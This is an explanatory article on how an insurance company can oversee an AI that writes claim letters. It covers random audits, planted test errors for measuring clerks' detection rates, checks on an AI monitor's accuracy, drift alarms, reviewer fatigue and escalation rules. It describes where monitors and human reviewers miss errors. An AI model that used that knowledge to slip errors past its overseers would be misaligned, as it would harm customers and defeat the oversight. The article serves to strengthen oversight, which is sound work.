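If one routine letter in 10,000 contained a disastrous error, such as one customer's medical records sent to another, about two would go out each week. With 300 random checks a week, the insurer would wait 33 weeks on average before it checked one. If auditors recognised only 60% of them, detecting one would take 56 weeks on average, and by then more than 100 customers' records would have gone to strangers.

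Much larger samples would be expensive, so rare and severe errors need other defences. Before using the AI, the insurer can test it on invented cases, such as two customers with the same name and street. It can also use ordinary software to block some actions, such as attaching a file whose customer number differs from the letter's. And it needs an easy way for customers and staff to report something odd.

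*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives some idea of how much such reports matter, drawing on a study of 22 incidents in one working system of AI agents. People who looked at what a user would see discovered about 70% of the incidents, while tests and automatic checks found almost none of the failures that looked plausible. Audits had prevented no new kind of failure but had blocked 87% of repeats. The percentages may be quite different elsewhere, since this is a single small system. Still, it seems sound for the insurer to write an automatic check whenever somebody finds a new kind of error, so that people can focus on errors nobody has seen before.

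### Testing the reviewers

These calculations depend on the detection rate, which the insurer can't learn from its clerks' ordinary work. If a clerk rejects ten of 600 refusals, there may have been ten errors or 50. The insurer can measure the rate by seeding a known number of errors and counting how many the clerks catch.

Real bombs and guns rarely appear in luggage, so airports have long used X-ray machines that project stored images of them onto scans of ordinary bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require these systems, which airports use both to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much.

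The European rules for testing airport screeners with false threats are a good model for an office that monitors AI outputs. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, the airport must be able to adjust how often the false threats appear. Screeners get no warning, but a message afterwards shows whether they caught the threat, missed it, or reacted when there was nothing there. The system stores each screener's results for at least 12 months.

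Our insurer plants 40 wrong letters a week among the 800 that clerks approve. The software must block any planted letter that a clerk approves, or the test will harm customers. After two and a half weeks, the clerks have seen 100 planted letters. If they caught 60, the team's detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

Judging individual clerks takes much longer. With 12 clerks, each sees three or four planted errors a week and needs about 30 weeks to see 100, so a monthly ranking of them would mostly reflect luck.

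False alarms need counting too, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A clerk who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of good letters has a d′ of about 2.6. A second clerk who catches 80% but wrongly rejects 10% has a d′ of 2.1. The second clerk catches more errors because they reject letters more readily, even though the first is better at telling good letters from bad.

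However, the insurer shouldn't rely much on the gap between these two clerks, which is only about 0.5. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 good ones gives a standard error of about 0.25 on a single reviewer's d′.

Planted errors also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that an office that plants only typing mistakes will overestimate the share of errors it catches. The insurer should copy the errors that its audits find, in about the same proportions. Realism is hard even for airports. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, some projected images contain visible flaws or show implausible situations.

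The planted errors also distort the measurement, because they probably make the clerks better at catching errors than they would be without the test. If 16 of the 800 letters are really wrong, adding 40 planted errors raises the share of wrong letters from 2% to nearly 7%, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. This helps the insurer, but the measured rate may not hold once the planting stops, so the insurer should keep planting errors permanently.

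### Having two clerks read the same letter

The insurer also has a second clerk read a tenth of the approval queue without seeing the first clerk's decision. This takes 13 hours a week and catches kinds of errors that the planted ones don't cover.

After about 12 weeks, the two readings cover 1,000 letters. Suppose each clerk rejected 12 of them, including seven that both rejected. The clerks agreed on 99% of the letters, but two clerks who each rejected 12 at random would agree on nearly 98%. The 17 letters that either clerk rejected are more informative, and the clerks agreed on only seven of those.

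These figures also give a rough estimate of how many errors both clerks missed. The second clerk caught seven of the first clerk's 12, or 58%. If all the rejections were right and the clerks erred independently, there were about 12/0.58 = 21 errors, so both missed about four. Clerks tend to overlook the same subtle mistakes, so the true number is probably higher.

When two clerks disagree about a letter, it should go to a third, more experienced person, whose decisions also show where the office's rules are unclear. If experienced people can't agree either, as with the research proposals in *TASTE*, the insurer has no error rate to measure and shouldn't claim to have one.

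### Checking the AI monitor

The monitor reads all 19,200 routine outputs. Suppose it flags 80% of the wrong ones and 0.5% of the correct ones. With 192 wrong outputs, it flags 154 wrong ones and 95 correct ones. A clerk needs about 21 hours to look at all 249.

Those two rates have to come from somewhere. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the usual method. People label a set of outputs that the monitor has also judged, which shows how often it is right about good outputs and about bad ones. If the monitor catches a share s of errors, flags a share a of correct outputs, and flags a share f of everything, then the true error rate is

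(f − a)/(s − a)

The insurer's monitor flags 1.3% of outputs, so the formula gives an error rate of (1.3% − 0.5%)/(80% − 0.5%), or about 1%. It seems the insurer could now stop its random audit and calculate the error rate from the monitor's flags.

The estimated error rate is very sensitive to a, the share of correct outputs that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 1.3% of all outputs, an a of 1% instead of 0.5% lowers the estimate to only about 0.4%, and an a of 1.5% makes it negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it corrected an automatic check of whether recommended films and products existed. For the films, the correction relied on three human labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

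Choi and colleagues also asked whether an AI judge saves human work when the aim is to measure accuracy. Eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs. On text questions, only six pairs would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit of the same precision. On questions with pictures, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time about GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as doing without it. The judges accepted too many wrong answers, and their high overall accuracy hid this. (At the insurer, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.)

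I expect the main point to apply to insurance letters too, although multiple-choice tests are very different from them and the calculation relied on idealised assumptions, some of which favoured the judges.

 A monitor is useful for finding errors, while people reading a random sample are still the better way to count them.

The errors that the monitor misses are especially hard to study because they are rare. Of the 18,951 outputs it passes each week, 38 are wrong, so a weekly random sample of 300 will contain at least one error in most fortnights. The insurer can gather evidence faster by planting another 40 errors a week among the routine letters before the monitor reads them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, which counts the planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. If the insurer's monitor flags 80% of the planted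 errors and the clerks uphold 80% of those flags, 36% of the planted errors get through.

The same paper proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. For payments held for one day, these times must total less than a day, or the money leaves before the problem is fixed.

### Noticing when something has changed

Error rates change when a supplier updates the model, when customers start sending different claims, or when somebody rewrites a policy. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants mostly failed to notice a collapse in an AI's performance. They suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect such changes, because they can track patterns across many cases.

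The insurer relies mainly on the random audit to detect a rise in errors. At the usual error rate, the audit finds an average of three errors a week and eight or more in only about 1% of weeks, so eight is a reasonable threshold for raising an alarm. If the error rate tripled, the audit would reach eight in about two weeks out of three. If the rate only doubled, the audit would reach eight in about one week in four, so the doubling could go unnoticed for a month.

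Simple counts can reveal possible problems faster. The AI normally refuses about 600 claims a week, and chance alone would rarely move that by more than 50. A jump to 800 is worth investigating the same day, even before anyone knows which refusals are wrong or whether a storm has just brought in many claims that the policies exclude.

The monitor's performance can also drift. Gan and Gan recommend testing the monitor regularly on new cases from current work, which can reveal that the work has moved beyond what the monitor handles well. A fixed set of old cases is still useful after a software update, since any change in the score must come from the software.

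### Conditions for the reviewers

Our insurer limits each clerk to 25 hours of review a week. Nobody has established the right number, and the evidence on fatigue is mixed. European aviation rules have normally limited people who screen hold baggage to 20 minutes of continuous images, followed by a break from them of at least ten minutes. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that radiologists mostly improved as they worked through a batch of mammograms. One likely reason is that they could look at each image for as long as they wanted, whereas a radar operator has to catch a signal before it disappears. Letting clerks set their own pace may therefore matter as much as giving them breaks, and a strict hourly quota would prevent this.

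The work also has to be bearable. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak points or focus on borderline cases. The insurer could let clerks choose some of the 100 extra letters in the weekly audit, since clerks are likely to know where the AI goes wrong.

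Reviewers also need practice without AI. Gan and Gan cite an observational study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, so this doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. Some regulators already require practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and a reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter or complete 40 supervised hours before returning.

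Practice is easier to neglect when the automated checker is good. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a weaker checker caught 87% of errors while the checker worked and 75% when it first failed. With a much better checker, the organisation caught 99% while the checker worked, but it had stopped practising and caught only 21.5% when the checker failed. These results come from a model with assumed costs, but the mechanism is plausible. Our insurer has each clerk write about six letters a week unaided for practice, which takes two hours.

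Finally, clerks should see the evidence before the AI's account of it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. At the insurer, the screen should show the policy clause and the receipt from their original files. A second AI's opinion can't replace this evidence if that AI read the same outdated policy.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

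Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies for poor oversight of agents. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | No benefit in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues |
| Showing how reliable each answer is | Better diagnoses in one randomised trial |
| Stating what an approval will cause | Fewer unsafe approvals in one small experiment |
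| Planted errors | Long use in airports |
| Breaks and rotation | Mixed results on fatigue |
| Practice without AI | Observational studies, mainly of pilots |
| Keeping reviewers independent of those who gain from approval | Mostly argument |
| Tracking whether reviewers stop asking for evidence | A new proposal |

Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't rely on tired reviewers noticing that they're tired. That is a good reason to start with these measures, even where evidence for them is limited. Reviewer independence is also easy to arrange. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly shouldn't approve refusals.

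Some of the remedies have drawbacks. Recording how long each clerk spends on a letter can reveal careless approval, but it is also workplace surveillance, and managers may later use the records to judge performance. Clerks who know they are being timed can leave a letter open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI.

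### Rules for changing the level of review

The insurer should write down its conditions for increasing or reducing review before it has a reason to want either. The thresholds below are examples, and another organisation would choose its own based on how serious its errors would be.

| What happens | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| Eight or more errors in a week's random audit | Doubles the sample and investigates |
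| One severe error | Has clerks approve every output of that type until it finds the cause |
| A new model, tool or type of claim | Has clerks approve the first 500 outputs affected |
| Clerks catch fewer than half of the last 100 planted errors | Cuts their workload and stops relaxing any review |
| The upper limit on the error rate falls below the point where review pays for itself | Cuts approval to a quarter of outputs, and later to 5% |

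The rules deliberately require only one severe error to tighten review, but thousands of clean checks to relax it. Relaxing review also slows the collection of evidence. When clerks read all 600 refusals a week, they check 5,000 in a little over eight weeks. If they read only 5% of refusals, or 30 a week, checking 5,000 would take more than three years.

The insurer should set in advance the dates on which it will decide whether to relax review. A manager who looks at the figures every week and cuts review the first time they look good will eventually mistake a lucky run for a real improvement. Someone who doesn't benefit from the savings should sign off on any decision to relax review, while any clerk should be able to trigger tighter review.

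An agent should also get a new risk ranking when its role expands. Burugupalli and colleagues would reconsider an agent's risk category if it gained the power to change records or start actions by itself.

### What it costs, and what is still missing

| Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Approving refusals and large sums | 133 |
| Reading what the monitor flags | 21 |
| Auditing 400 routine outputs | 67 |
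| Handling planted errors | 9 |
| Second readings | 13 |
| Practice without AI | 24 |
| Total | 267 |

Twelve clerks can do this with some time to spare, which they need because work arrives unevenly. At £25 an hour, the work costs about £6,700 a week, or 33p per output. The monitor, the software and the analyst cost extra.

If 2% of the outputs that clerks approve by hand are wrong, the AI makes 208 errors a week in all. About 75 of these get through if clerks catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they approve by hand and uphold 80% of the monitor's correct flags. If clerks read everything and caught the same 60%, 83 would get through, and the work would take more than six times as many hours. But if the monitor catches only half of the errors instead of 80%, about 122 get through, so reading everything is safer, though it still takes far more hours.

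The insurer can check most of these assumptions within a few months. It will take much longer to learn whether its clerks are losing skill, because a small test can't detect a small decline. Gan and Gan propose following organisations over time because existing studies don't show whether less practice causes worse unaided checking.

Monitoring is harder for small organisations because they need about as many checks as large ones. An insurer whose AI produces 20,000 outputs a week can easily check 300 of them, but a law firm whose AI produces only 200 cannot reach that number. Even if the firm read every document its AI drafts, it would need almost six months to complete 5,000 checks. It could use evidence from other firms that have the same system, but their clients, contracts and reviewers will differ from its own.
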